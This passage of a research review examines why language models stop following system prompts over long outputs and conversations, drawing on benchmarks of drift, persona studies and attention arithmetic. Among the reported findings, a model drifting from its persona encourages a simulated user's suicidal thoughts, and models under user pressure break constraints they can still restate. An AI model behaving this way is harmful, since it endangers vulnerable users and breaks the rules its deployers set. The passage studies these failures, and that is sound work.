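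When the task stays the same, accuracy may not fall by half during a test. *SEQUOR* (2026) gave models a single constraint in the first turn and tested them over 50 turns. The models' average accuracy fell by 26% from the first turn to the last, so any half-life lies beyond turn 50.

*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) comes closer to following a single influence. It compares conversations with and without a peak in user disclosure at turn 7, followed by four turns of low disclosure. By turn 11, the fitted difference in the model's behaviour was still 78% of its original size for Qwen3-32B, but only 38% for Phi-4. Under exponential decay, these figures would correspond to half-lives of about 11 and 3 turns. However, the model's replies to the disclosure remain in the conversation, so the result combines the disclosure's direct effect on later replies with its indirect effect through the earlier ones.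 Turns also vary in length, so any conversion to tokens is a guess.

### From 200 tokens of useful context to 32,000

Researchers studied how far back language models use their context before they asked about half-lives. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018), Khandelwal and colleagues gave LSTM networks only the most recent n tokens and compared their predictions with those the same networks made with the full context. They defined the effective context size as the n at which perplexity came within 1–2% of its value with unlimited context, which was about 200 tokens on average. Word order stopped mattering beyond the most recent 50 or so tokens.

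The figure of 200 depends on the chosen threshold, just as a half-life depends on the choice of one half. The loss improved gradually as n grew from 5 to 1,000, and there was no distance at which earlier text suddenly became useless.

*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that the predictions of transformers trained on long texts were still improving at 32,000 tokens of context. This is compatible with a fading prompt, because the influence of one passage can fade while distant text as a whole stays useful.

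Suppose for illustration that a token d positions back contributes k/d and that contributions add up. The text between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens back then contributes about 2.3k in total, as much as the text between 100 and 1,000 tokens back. A 100-token prompt contributes about 0.1k from 1,000 tokens away and 0.01k from 10,000. The model would keep gaining from a longer context because there is more text at greater distances, but the prompt's contribution would shrink because its length is fixed.

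*A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) removed one earlier sentence at a time to measure how much each contributed to predicting later text. At short range, about 90% of sentences improved the prediction. That proportion fell gradually with distance, to 55–60% beyond 500 tokens. Sentences with no real effect would appear to help about 50% of the time.

These are averages over ordinary prose, and distant text helps predict some tokens more than others. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* found that repeated sequences of words in the context strongly affect the next prediction, while tokens that were very common in training gain less from a longer context. A system prompt's effect could be just as uneven. A rule about discount codes might change almost nothing for 2,000 tokens and then determine the answer when a user asks for one. The average gap per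 token would stay close to zero, and a half-life calculated from it would miss the one place where the rule mattered.

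## How behaviour changes over long outputs and conversations

A prompt's effect on token probabilities can shrink without any change a reader would notice, so researchers also test whether the output still does what the prompt asked for. The results depend on who writes the text after the prompt. In a single uninterrupted output, the model writes every later token, and the text it has already written under the prompt helps to keep the behaviour going. In a conversation, the user keeps adding text that may move the model away from that behaviour.

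### Early and late text in a single output

Yang and colleagues compared the early and late parts of the same texts. They had GPT-2 Medium write 256 or 512 tokens with a requested sentiment or topic, using a method called Air-Decoding. This method uses one prefix for each attribute, such as positive and negative, and favours tokens that are more probable under the requested one. They then scored how well each half of the text matched the request:

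| Part of the text | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| 256-token texts, first half | 94.33% | 93.45% |
| 256-token texts, second half | 91.83% | 86.05% |
| 512-token texts, first half | 92.47% | 88.23% |
| 512-token texts, second half | 74.93% | 74.90% |

The first half of a 512-token text covers the same positions as a complete 256-token text and scores about the same (92% versus 94% for sentiment, 88% versus 87% for topic), so we can read the rows as a single timeline. Topic control weakens from the start, while sentiment control barely changes for 256 tokens and then drops by 17 points. Complete 512-token texts still score 89% for sentiment, so a test that scores only whole outputs would miss most of the decline.

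If half of all texts would be positive without any control, a score of 50% means the prefix no longer has any effect. On that assumption, a little over half of its initial effect remains in the last 256 tokens. GPT-2 Medium may also have become less coherent as the text grew longer, which could lower the scores even if the prefix's influence had not faded.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports a much larger test on GPT-4o mini, a commercial model from July 2024. Each request contained a meaningless text of 20 to 10,240 words and 1 to 256 rules, each requiring the model to replace one word with another. A program checked all 642,430 places where a rule applied. Because the text has no meaning, a model that has lost a rule can't infer the right word from context, except from its own earlier replacements.

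Accuracy was level at the start of an answer. After that, each doubling of the word's position lowered the log-odds of a correct replacement by 2.67, which divides the odds by about 14. The odds therefore fall as a power of the position and have no fixed half-life. If accuracy is 99.9% at some point in this decline, it is 98.6% after one doubling, 83% after two and 25% after three. A steady loss can therefore go unnoticed for a long stretch before the output visibly fails. This may be why behaviour can stay almost perfect while the prompt's trace in the hidden states is already shrinking.

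Accuracy at the start of the answer also depended on the length of the input. It was about the same for texts of 41 to 320 words and lower for longer ones, but this difference disappeared deep in the answer. Rewriting a long list also requires a model to keep its place, so some errors may be unrelated to the rules. The result comes from one independent researcher's preprint on one older model.

Kutomanov also summarises LongGenBench, which sets requirements for particular places in an answer of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. Models noticeably departed from their instructions after about 4,000 tokens. Qwen2-72B met 24% of the requirements at 16,000 tokens, and about 45% of the long answers degenerated into repetition.

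*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) reports a similar collapse for outputs with up to 500 sections. Most of the models met their requirements in tasks of 5 to 50 sections. In the 500-section task, 100 sections had a specific requirement, and no model wrote more than 40 of those correctly. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 wrote fewer correct sections in that task than in the 200-section one. Fading alone can't explain this if the requirements had the same spacing in both tasks, because the first 200 sections of the longer task should then have gone as well as the whole shorter task. The request for 500 sections probably changed how the models wrote from the start, for example by making them stop early. Similarly, in LongGenBench, Qwen2-72B wrote 94% of the prescribed parts at 16,000 tokens but only 66% at 32,000.

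### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before their final answer, which puts thousands of tokens between an instruction and the text it applies to. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found that models followed instructions less well when their chains of thought were longer, both when researchers made a model continue reasoning and when its training favoured longer reasoning. The paper suggests that models become more likely to overlook a constraint because the answer is further from the request.

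*When Thinking Fails* (2025) found almost no link between the length of a model's reasoning and its effect on instruction following. For each request, the paper compared how well a model followed instructions with and without reasoning, then correlated the difference with the length of the reasoning. For three Claude models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.2-1B, the correlations on two benchmarks lay between −0.07 and 0.09, so length accounted for less than 1% of the variation in that difference. A few smaller models had slightly stronger correlations, with no consistent pattern.

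The two findings can both be right. Whatever makes a request need long reasoning may also affect how easy its constraints are to meet, so a correlation across requests could hide a real effect of length. But making a model reason past the point where it would have stopped may disrupt it for reasons unrelated to the distance between the request and the answer. Inserting irrelevant text of the same length between them would test the effect of distance more directly.

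### Two chatbots talking to each other

Li and colleagues built an early benchmark for conversations with 100 system prompts of five kinds: the language to speak, the character to play, the format of an answer, facts to remember, and how to respond to multiple-choice questions. Two copies of the same model, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds.

To test the chatbot at a given round, the software replaces the other speaker's latest message with a probe question and generates a new answer. The probe is left out of the continuing conversation, so testing one round doesn't affect the next. A short Python function then scores the answer from 0 to 1. Some probes invite answers that break the chatbot's instruction. For example, a chatbot that must always respond with joy is asked to describe its most disappointing experience.

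In 200 conversations with a chatbot playing the user, LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted from its own system prompt and increasingly followed the other chatbot's. It had never seen that prompt and could only have picked it up from the other chatbot's messages. Li and colleagues also ran conversations in which the other chatbot had no system prompt, and concluded that the competing prompt did not cause the drift.

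In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) studied echoing, a related failure in which one model gradually mirrors the other. They tested GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus on 50 personas, with three conversations per persona and at most 20 messages in each. The model playing the persona read either an ordinary transcript with role labels or one in which the software had relabelled every message as the model's own or its partner's. The wording and order of the messages stayed the same, but relabelling reduced persona drift in all three models and, according to human checks, eliminated echoing. Some of the drift between two chatbots therefore comes from confusion about who said what rather than from the length of the text.

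Luo and Laban measured drift by asking about the persona's concerns, emotions and motivations before and during the conversation, then comparing the meanings of the answers. This method can count natural developments as drift. An anxious persona who feels calmer after a supportive conversation will answer differently, even if the model is playing the persona perfectly.

### Fifty turns under the same rules

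Tests with a simulated user who asks ordinary questions are closer to normal use. *SEQUOR* ran 1,400 conversations of 50 turns with 11 models. Its rules, such as "All responses must be snarky" and "Don't use any pronouns", come from real chats and exclude those that models tend to satisfy without being told. The rules appear in the user's messages instead of a system prompt. A model passes a turn only if its reply follows every rule in force.

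| Rules in force | Average fall in accuracy, turn 1 to 50 | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One from the first turn | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three from the first turn | 38% | 25% |
| One at first, then two more | 63% | 40% |
| A mixture of additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

Part of the 63% comes from models having three rules to follow at the end instead of one. But models given the three rules over several turns did worse than when they were given three rules in the first turn, even though the later rules were closer to the reply. So distance from an instruction can't be the only problem.

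Truncation may explain some of the decline. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software dropped the oldest text, which could include the rule. In the mixed setting, every rule in force appeared within the previous 15 turns, so the 27% fall there is better evidence of drift.

When a new rule replaced the old one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level and then fell faster than it had the first time. Equal-weight dilution predicts a slower fall, because a rule that arrives late starts with a small share of attention, but that share shrinks more slowly as each new message adds proportionally less text. Accuracy may have fallen faster partly because replies written under the old rule remained in the conversation.

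A language model, GPT-oss-120B, judged the replies. In a separate check, it caught about 99% of deliberate violations but wrongly failed 11.5% of answers that followed the rule. These false failures make every turn look worse, but they can't produce a decline unless they become more common later in the conversation. In other settings, judge models can pass far too many answers. Kutomanov cites a test by Harada and colleagues in which answers had to follow ten instructions at once. The success rate was 66% when a judge model scored the answers and 21% when a program did.

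Tests scored by a program also show a decline over several turns. In MMMT-IF, which Kutomanov summarises, models answer questions about images while requirements on the form of the answer accumulate. The share of requirements met, averaged over three models, fell from 0.81 in the first turn to 0.64 in the twentieth. Multi-IF has only three turns, and all 14 models did worse with each additional turn. The score for OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 0.877 to 0.707. Both tests add requirements as the conversation continues, so part of the decline comes from having more requirements to meet, though Multi-IF also found that models stopped meeting some requirements they had met in earlier turns.

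When a prompt contains many rules, a small drop in how often a model follows each one can cause a large drop in how often it follows them all. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) found that failures on different rules are almost uncorrelated (mean correlation 0.067), so the chance of following all of them is close to the product of the separate chances. If a model follows each of ten rules 95% of the time, it follows all ten about 60% of the time. If each rate falls to 90%, it follows all ten about 35% of the time.

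### Drift without a system prompt

Models can also drift from behaviour learned in training. *The Assistant Axis* analyses conversations in which the models had no system prompt, so a fading prompt can't explain why they moved away from their usual assistant persona.

To find the direction that represents this persona, the researchers had each model play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, with five system prompts and 240 questions per role. For each role, they averaged the hidden states at a middle layer over the replies in which the model had taken it on. They did the same for the model's default replies and subtracted:

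axis = average default state − average of the role states

A reply's score is its projection onto this axis. Pushing hidden states away from the assistant end of the axis made the models more willing to take on other identities.

Three other language models played the users in separate runs, with 100 conversations per domain of up to 15 turns each. Scores fell much lower in conversations about therapy or the philosophy of AI than in those about coding or writing, whichever model played the user.

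The user's latest message largely explains this difference. A regression on the meaning of that message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's score, but only about 10% of the variation in how much the score had changed since the previous reply. The score therefore depends more on the user's latest message than on the previous score. Technical questions, requests for checklists and edits to a draft kept models close to the assistant persona. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests for a distinctive literary voice moved them away from it. If therapy and philosophy conversations contain more of these latter messages as they go on, the average score will fall with each turn even if length itself has no effect.

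A model that moves away from the assistant persona can give harmful responses. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. In a separate test, models were prompted to play roles, and the further a model's first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often it gave harmful answers in the next turn (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The role itself also mattered. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demon role led to more harmful answers.

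Three of the five researchers work at Anthropic, so the paper is a rare statement by a developer's staff about long conversations. The researchers conclude that training steers models towards a persona but "only loosely tethers them to it". They tested models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, so the figures don't show how far Anthropic's Claude models drift.

A persona learned in training and one set by a prompt can fade for different reasons. The trained persona is part of the weights, which are the same at every token, so a longer text doesn't dilute it. A prompted persona depends on text in the context window, and the model may return to its trained default if that text loses influence.

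*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the idea that models drift back towards their default. Leins and colleagues had four models play students with moderate or severe ADHD symptoms in 28-turn conversations with a friend about the school day. Four judge models rated the symptoms after every four turns. The researchers left out mild and default personas because earlier work had found negligible drift in them. That finding fits the idea, since a persona close to the default has little distance to drift. However, a student who starts by describing a lecture and later talks about homework may also show different symptoms because the subject has changed.

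### Remembering a rule and following it

A model may still be able to state an instruction after it has stopped following it. Leins and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models gave stable answers to direct questions about their persona while their spontaneous behaviour matched that persona less and less. Tests that use direct questions could therefore miss drift that occurs in normal conversation.

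*Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) measured how often models working on a written proposal break constraints they can still recall. A case counts if the final proposal stretches or breaks a hard constraint even though the model can restate the constraints with at least 80% accuracy. As the title indicates, this did happen. The benchmark compares six turns in which the user only says "Continue" with six turns in which the user pushes increasingly for a more novel or ambitious proposal. This separates the effect of more turns from the effect of the user's requests, which most conversation tests mix together.

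Asking a chatbot to repeat its instructions is therefore a poor way for a developer to check whether it is still following them.

### Whether drift levels off

If drift settled at some level, a developer could test a chatbot for a few turns and know roughly how it would behave later. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it does settle. They compared the next-token probabilities of three open models (two versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2-7B) with those of GPT-4.1, which served as a model that stays on task. At turn t, drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tested model's distribution q and the reference distribution p:

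Dₜ = Σ q(y) · ln(q(y) / p(y))

The sum runs over possible tokens y, and identical distributions give zero.

In one task, the models had to write exactly three bullet points in a formal tone while the user made increasingly conflicting requests over eight turns. In another, they played customers of a shop or an airline. The divergence fluctuated within a band instead of growing steadily, at around 15 for Llama-3.1-70B and 17.5 for Llama-3.1-8B in the bullet-point task. Dongre and colleagues also fitted the equation

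Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b·Dₜ + noise

They interpret a negative b as a force that pulls the model back towards an equilibrium at −a/b.

The flat curves are reasonable evidence that drift didn't keep growing in these short conversations, but the regression adds little. Noise alone makes b negative, because an unusually high reading is likely to be followed by a lower one. If true drift rose by 0.5 every turn indefinitely and each reading had random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the regression over eight turns would give b ≈ −0.5 and an equilibrium of 3, even though true drift would be 4 at turn 8 and still rising.

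The choice of reference is also a problem because Llama and GPT-4.1 assign different probabilities to many tokens whatever the conversation. Much of a divergence of 15 may therefore have nothing to do with drift. If both models drifted in the same way, the divergence could stay flat.

Eight turns are too few to distinguish levelling off from a slow power-law decline. An influence that falls as t^(−0.6), where t is the turn number, loses 71% of its initial value by turn 8 but only another 9 percentage points by turn 15, so the later decline would look almost flat on a graph. In *SEQUOR*'s much longer conversations, accuracy kept declining over all 50 turns when the rules stayed the same. The shape of the decline may also depend on the task, since *ContextEcho* (2026) found that persona drift in long coding sessions appeared early and then eased slightly.

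### Which instructions fade first

Li and colleagues' main result averages over five kinds of instruction, so ranking those kinds requires comparing tests that used different models, lengths and scoring methods.

The prompt's language seems to last longest, since it was the only feature of a prompt that Xiang's classifier could still detect in the output around token 512. However, a single switch to another language can be enough to keep the text that follows in that language.

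Models can recall facts long after they were given because a direct question identifies the fact needed. In Maldonado Romero's privacy test, models showed no reliable decline in revealing personal details over six unrelated turns. Keeping up a persona involves many small choices that nobody asks about directly, so the model has more chances to slip back into its default style. This fits the finding that models can describe a persona accurately while no longer behaving like it.

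How well a model follows a formatting rule depends on where in the answer the rule applies. Kutomanov describes a 2026 study by Mittal in which models had to meet formatting requirements while working on increasingly difficult tasks. Compliance fell by 2% to 21% overall, but by as much as 50% for requirements that applied at the end of the answer. A model following a rule about every bullet point can copy the bullets it has already written, but it has no earlier examples to copy when a rule applies only to the final line.

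Compliance with prohibitions hardly fell in Mittal's test, but a model can obey many prohibitions by chance, so this doesn't show that it retains them better. If only 5% of answers would normally contain a forbidden word, a model that ignored the rule would still score 95%. *SEQUOR* avoids this problem by excluding rules that models usually follow anyway. Mittal also varied the difficulty of the task, not the distance from the prompt. Neither test covers a rule against revealing a secret.

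Sentiment and topic faded differently in Yang and colleagues' texts, but this could be because the sentiment prefixes were words and the topic prefixes were learned vectors.

### Drift in 2026 models

Newer models still drift, but by very different amounts. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best in *SEQUOR*, yet its accuracy was below 60% at turn 50 when it had three rules to follow. Leins and colleagues tested five prompt-based corrections for persona drift across GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models, and drift remained under all five.

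In a September 2026 extension to *ContextEcho*, Claude Opus 5 drifted most, GPT-6 hardly at all, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between. The two Claude models differed despite coming from the same developer, so it is risky to apply one model's rate of drift to another.

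## Whether the prompt is forgotten or overwritten

A chatbot may stop following its system prompt in a long conversation for several reasons. The amount of other text may have diluted the prompt's influence. Later text may have given the model better evidence of how to continue. Or the prompt may have stopped influencing the model directly much earlier, while the text it had shaped kept the behaviour going until something broke the pattern. The cause matters because shortening the conversation should restore the influence of a diluted prompt but may not help if later text has outweighed it.

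### The case for each explanation

Dilution doesn't depend on what the later text is about. In one test, Xiang followed the prompts with Wikipedia sentences in random order instead of continuous passages, and the decay exponents in untrained Pythia-160m changed by no more than 0.01. An untrained network has learned nothing about language, so it can't use later text as evidence, yet the prompt's trace still fades. In trained networks, extra attention to the prompt slows the fading.

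A language model learns to predict each token from everything before it. A system prompt is good evidence of what should come next, but thirty replies in a different style may be better. On the overwriting view, the model can draw on the prompt as easily at token 10,000 as at token 10, but other evidence outweighs it. Chatbots that pick up each other's instructions fit this view, since each one reads more and more messages that reflect the other's prompt.

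A behaviour that persists through the generated text depends least on the prompt, which only has to shape the first few sentences. A model that has begun in French or in a cheerful tone will usually continue that way. The behaviour lasts as long as the text displays it, and one lapse can end it.

All three can operate at once, and the arithmetic of attention doesn't keep dilution and overwriting apart. Suppose each of the prompt's P tokens scores g higher than a neutral token, and the later text has N neutral tokens and M competing tokens that score h higher than neutral ones. Then

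share = P·e^g / (P·e^g + N + M·e^h)

A 100-token prompt with g = 4 gets 85% of the attention when 1,000 neutral tokens follow it. If a new instruction that scores as high as the prompt replaces 100 of those neutral tokens, the prompt's share falls to 46%, even though the text is the same length. Pure dilution is the special case in which all later tokens have the same score.

### What each explanation predicts

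| | Filler or contrary text of equal length | A direct question about the prompt | Removing the prompt midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure dilution | Both weaken the prompt equally | Gets harder as the text grows | Matters less as the text grows, whatever the text says |
| Overwriting | Filler does little, contrary text does a lot | Stays easy | Changes the output a lot after filler, little after contrary text |
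| Survival in the text | Both interrupt the pattern, and contrary text sets a new one | Hard, unless the text shows the answer | Leaves visible habits intact but abolishes rules the text doesn't show |

To test whether the prompt has been forgotten, researchers need to compare runs with and without the prompt after the same text. Measuring behaviour alone isn't enough, because text that contradicts the prompt would change the output even if the prompt kept its full influence. Most existing studies don't make this comparison.

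Recovery after a reminder doesn't show which explanation is right either. In an example from Dongre and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B exceeded its word limit as conflicting style requests built up, then complied again when a message at turn 4 restated the constraints. A reminder is close to the reply, provides fresh evidence, and puts the rule back into the recent text, so it should help under every explanation.

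### Real sessions against filler

*ContextEcho* compares real text with filler of the same length. Its main test uses a coding session with 1,242 user turns, in which a Claude model took 9,643 steps. At 12 points, the researchers copied the session so far and asked a model to set the coding aside and answer a short question, such as what its favourite programming language is. They asked the same question after Lorem-ipsum-style filler with the same character count and turn structure. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the model's usual assistant manner, which includes disclaiming personal preferences. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

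Of 23 models from ten organisations, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. The gap was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about zero for Claude Opus 4.1, so models from one developer can differ almost as much as the whole field. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones shifted the answers about as much as the original session, but content-free filler did not, which suggests that length alone does not cause drift. This is consistent with the idea that the model responds to the kind of text it is reading.

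In a second test, the latest message, sent after either the real session or the filler, told the model to output a single shell command with no introduction or formatting. The four Claude models broke this rule more often after the real session, and several models from other developers wrote far longer answers. The instruction was equally close to the reply in both cases, so distance can't explain the difference. However, newer models often scored near the maximum on strict formats.

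These results show that content alone can change behaviour. They don't show whether longer text dilutes a prompt's influence, because the assistant manner comes mainly from training and is stored in the weights, where longer text can't dilute it. A filler control could give a different result for a rule that appears only in the system prompt.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. When the researchers extended the test to 57 sessions, the average gap was 0.165 according to the main judge, but across five judge models, some averages were positive and others negative. The judges agreed, though, that Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Simple counts of hedging phrases, expressions of preference and similar features, which don't require a judge, also detected the shift in the main session.

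### Does shortening the session help?

Compaction replaces part of a session with a shorter summary. If dilution alone caused the drift, the drift should partly reverse afterwards. In the main *ContextEcho* session, drift in four Claude models rose after a compaction about as often as it fell. Across 169 compactions in the larger collection, the gap changed by −0.03 on average, within the ±0.08 range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful change.

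The larger sample is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from Claude Sonnet 5, whose average gap was only 0.165, so a change of 0.08 would have removed about half the drift and still counted as no change. In the main measurements, the model also read a window of about 30,000 characters, so a compaction may have changed the text in that window without shortening it. We can still say that compaction didn't reliably undo drift. Overwriting would explain this, because a summary of a coding session is still text about coding.

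The timing of drift also counts against slow accumulation. Some models drifted within a few steps and others after tens of steps, while one stayed nearly level over 1,500 steps. In the larger collection, the gap was already present a tenth of the way through the sessions. A rerun using complete sessions instead of the fixed window gave the same pattern, so the window size doesn't explain the early onset.

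### The same number of turns with different requests

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026), also titled *Models Recall What They Violate*, tests prompted rules more directly. Seven models wrote research proposals from 38 briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints. Over six turns, the models received either neutral requests or pressure for a more ambitious design.

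On a scale from 0 to 4, adherence was 0.325 points lower under pressure than after the neutral turns. Adjusting for the length of the final proposal made the difference 0.337, so longer proposals don't explain it. Average adherence was only slightly lower after six neutral turns (3.66) than for proposals written in one turn (3.77), and even that drop may come from the scoring. A stricter judge scored one of the seven models in the neutral condition, and its scores for that model were about 0.81 points lower. This would lower the average across the seven models by 0.12, enough to account for the whole drop.

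The test results favour overwriting, but the conversations were short and the violations often mild. In 91% of the pressure runs where the model restated a constraint correctly but still broke it, the main judge decided that the model had stretched a constraint, not clearly violated it. Human raters were stricter and found an outright violation in 7.7% of the one-turn proposals and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

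*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) gives some evidence for forgetting. It tested four open-weight models on constraint problems over several turns. A solver (a program that checks logical constraints) separated contradictions from drift, in which the earlier commitments are consistent with each other but the model's answer fails to respect them. Once the models received structured feedback, almost all the remaining errors were drift, and accuracy fell steeply with more turns. Nothing later contradicted the dropped commitments, so contrary evidence is an unlikely cause. But the feedback removed most contradictions, so it is less surprising that most of the remaining errors were drift. Each turn may also add commitments, so accuracy could have fallen because the models had more commitments to track, not because the text was longer.

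### Slower fading on shuffled text

Xiang's shuffled sentences had no effect on untrained Pythia-160m, but in the deep layers of trained models they made the prompt offset fade more slowly. For prompts that differed by one word, the decay exponent in layer 15 of Pythia-1b fell from 0.60 to 0.48. At that rate, the offset would keep 11% of its size over a hundredfold increase in distance, instead of 6%. The change was smaller in Pythia-160m (0.69 to 0.61 in layer 11) and in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where no exponent moved by more than 0.06. Shuffling had little effect in the first four layers, which depend mostly on direct attention to the prompt.

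Xiang suggests that the deep layers attend to relevant recent material in coherent text, and that this displaces the prompt. Recent text would then overwrite the prompt inside the network, even if no later instruction contradicted it. Xiang did not test this, and the result has at least one other possible explanation. The exponent describes only the part of the offset that different texts share. Shuffled passages may resemble each other more than coherent ones do, which would make the shared part last longer in shuffled text even if the prompt's total effect did not.

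Coherence accounts for only a modest part of the decay. In Pythia-1b, four-fifths of the exponent remained after shuffling, although the shuffled text still consisted of meaningful sentences that could compete with the prompt. As distance from the prompt grew, the local exponent on shuffled text fell from about 0.5 to 0.3 in the larger Pythia model but rose from about 0.45 to 1.0 in the smaller one, so the prompt's influence on the smaller model was fading fast by the end. Simple displacement of the prompt by later text doesn't predict that rise.

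### Why a faded trace can still be retrievable

All of Xiang's main measurements use text that the model can continue without using the prompt. A question about the prompt can give the prompt's tokens much higher attention scores, because each score depends on the current token's query as well as on the stored key. The stored keys stay the same throughout the conversation.

If a ten-token rule is followed by 10,000 other tokens and all tokens have the same attention score, the rule gets 0.1% of the attention. If a question then raises the scores of the rule's tokens by 7, the rule gets 52%. The hidden state might therefore contain almost no trace of the rule before the question and a great deal of it a few tokens later. The offset measures how much of the prompt the hidden state contains at a given position, not how much the model could still retrieve through attention.

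Xiang's bound holds for any continuation, including one that ends with a question about the prompt, so in principle no question could retrieve the prompt once the text is long enough. In trained networks, however, the bound takes effect only at lengths far beyond any real conversation.

Kruthof shows that models can break constraints they still restate correctly. After each of the first five turns, the model was asked in a separate copy of the conversation to restate the objective, the constraints and the forbidden moves. The last restatement averaged 97.3% accuracy, and all 1,423 answers that did not run into the output limit scored at least 80%. Under the main judge, the share of pressure runs that broke a constraint despite a correct restatement ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. Under a second judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%.

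This rules out irretrievable forgetting over six turns. It is consistent with both overwriting and a milder form of dilution, in which the prompt fades by default but a question brings it back. Kruthof also points out that the brief was still in the context during the test, so the models could copy it out without having remembered anything.

Reading the model's hidden states would be more informative than asking it questions. Researchers could train a classifier to identify the prompt's rule from the hidden states, then apply it when the model breaks that rule. If the classifier succeeded, the hidden states would still contain the rule, but it would have too little effect on the output. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the next relevant query might bring the information back.

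### Old text that keeps interfering

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, found that new text does not erase old text, although the word "overwriting" suggests that it does. They gave models a stream of updates to 46 keys, such as "visual art" and "landform", then asked for the latest value of each key. Each key received between 3 and 400 values.

Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same key. Accuracy fell more slowly in larger models, but the size of the context window made no significant difference. Telling the models to forget the old values helped only a little. Wang and Sun also report that accuracy fell when they held the input length constant and increased the amount of interfering material.

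The old values competed with the current one even though they were further back and the stream had explicitly replaced them. They resembled the right answer, and there were up to 399 of them against one current value. A system prompt can be similarly outnumbered, because it usually states a rule once, while hundreds of later sentences may bear on the same choice. This kind of interference would weaken the prompt faster than neutral text of equal length, but the prompt would still compete with the later text.

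Interference could also explain why models in the *SEQUOR* test stopped following a replacement rule faster than the original one, because the old rule and the replies that followed it were still in the conversation. The RELAPSE-Code benchmark in *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) checks whether a model's code keeps obeying a rule after the user has revoked it. If it does, old instructions can have too much influence as well as too little.

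### Outweighing a prompt without weakening it

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) provides a mathematical form for overwriting. It treats examples in the input as evidence that changes a model's "belief", meaning the probability it gives to one behaviour over another. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that probability followed an S-shaped curve as examples accumulated. A curve of this kind has the form

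ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + k·N^c

where p is the probability of the behaviour, N is the number of examples, b is the starting point, and k and c are constants. The left-hand side is the log-odds. Activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the hidden states, shifted the curve, and the paper explains this as a change in the model's belief.

Suppose a system prompt also sets b. One prompt favours a behaviour (b = 2) and another discourages it (b = −2), so the probabilities start at 88% and 12%. The same contrary text then follows both prompts and lowers the log-odds by 6, so the probabilities fall to 1.8% and 0.03%. The gap shrinks from 76 percentage points to less than 2, and a researcher comparing probabilities might conclude that the model had forgotten its prompt. In log-odds, however, the prompts still differ by 4, as they did at the start, so the contrary text has outweighed the first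 prompt without weakening its effect.

Dilution would shrink the difference in log-odds itself, so researchers could tell the two apart by reporting log-odds alongside probabilities. The poem experiments with Llama-3.1-8B averaged changes in raw probability, so they can't show which of the two made the prompt's effect decline. The additive form is a simplification, and the evidence for it comes from example-based tasks in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It may not carry over to a system prompt in a long conversation.

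### What the generated text preserves

Xiang's free-generation test is the most direct evidence that generated text can preserve a prompt's effect. Around token 512, the classifier could still identify the prompt's language more than 80% of the time, but not its wording or genre. The classifier sometimes reached about 60% accuracy on random splits of outputs from a single prompt, so the result for language is well above chance.

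The hidden states kept no unusually lasting trace of the language, so the model probably inferred it from the preceding text when generating later tokens. This would also explain the Qwen runs that switched to Chinese, which Xiang describes as the model's dominant mode, since no remaining influence was strong enough to return them to the original language.

The classifier probably misses some of what the text preserves besides the prompt's language. It ignored word order and counted words in windows of 32 tokens for Qwen and only 8 for Pythia. Eight tokens are about six words, often too few to tell a news report from a story. A person reading the whole output might recognise the genre easily. Xiang also left the prompt in place throughout, so the test doesn't show that the language would have survived without it.

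Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Response, Always a Response*, did work with text whose prompt was gone. They placed a generic sentence in front of a passage, telling the model that an AI assistant had written what followed, and measured how much more probable each token became on average:

gain = average of [ln p(token | sentence, earlier text) − ln p(token | earlier text)]

In four small base models, machine-generated passages gained more than human-written ones. The machine-generated passages therefore kept signs of having been written as an assistant's response. Bao and colleagues describe this as a hidden dependence on the missing prompt, but the passage contains only words, so a difference in style could produce it. The result also concerns the broad situation of answering as an assistant, and doesn't show that anyone could recover a specific instruction.

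Text can also lose information when a model rewrites it repeatedly. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence, then rephrase the result, up to 50 times, with no access to earlier versions. When the model always chose the most probable token, it usually fell into a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Llama-3.1-8B started from the same sentence and settled into a different cycle. The models received the request to rephrase at every step, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of removing a prompt, but it does show how a model's own tendencies can replace features of the original text when the model works only from its previous output.

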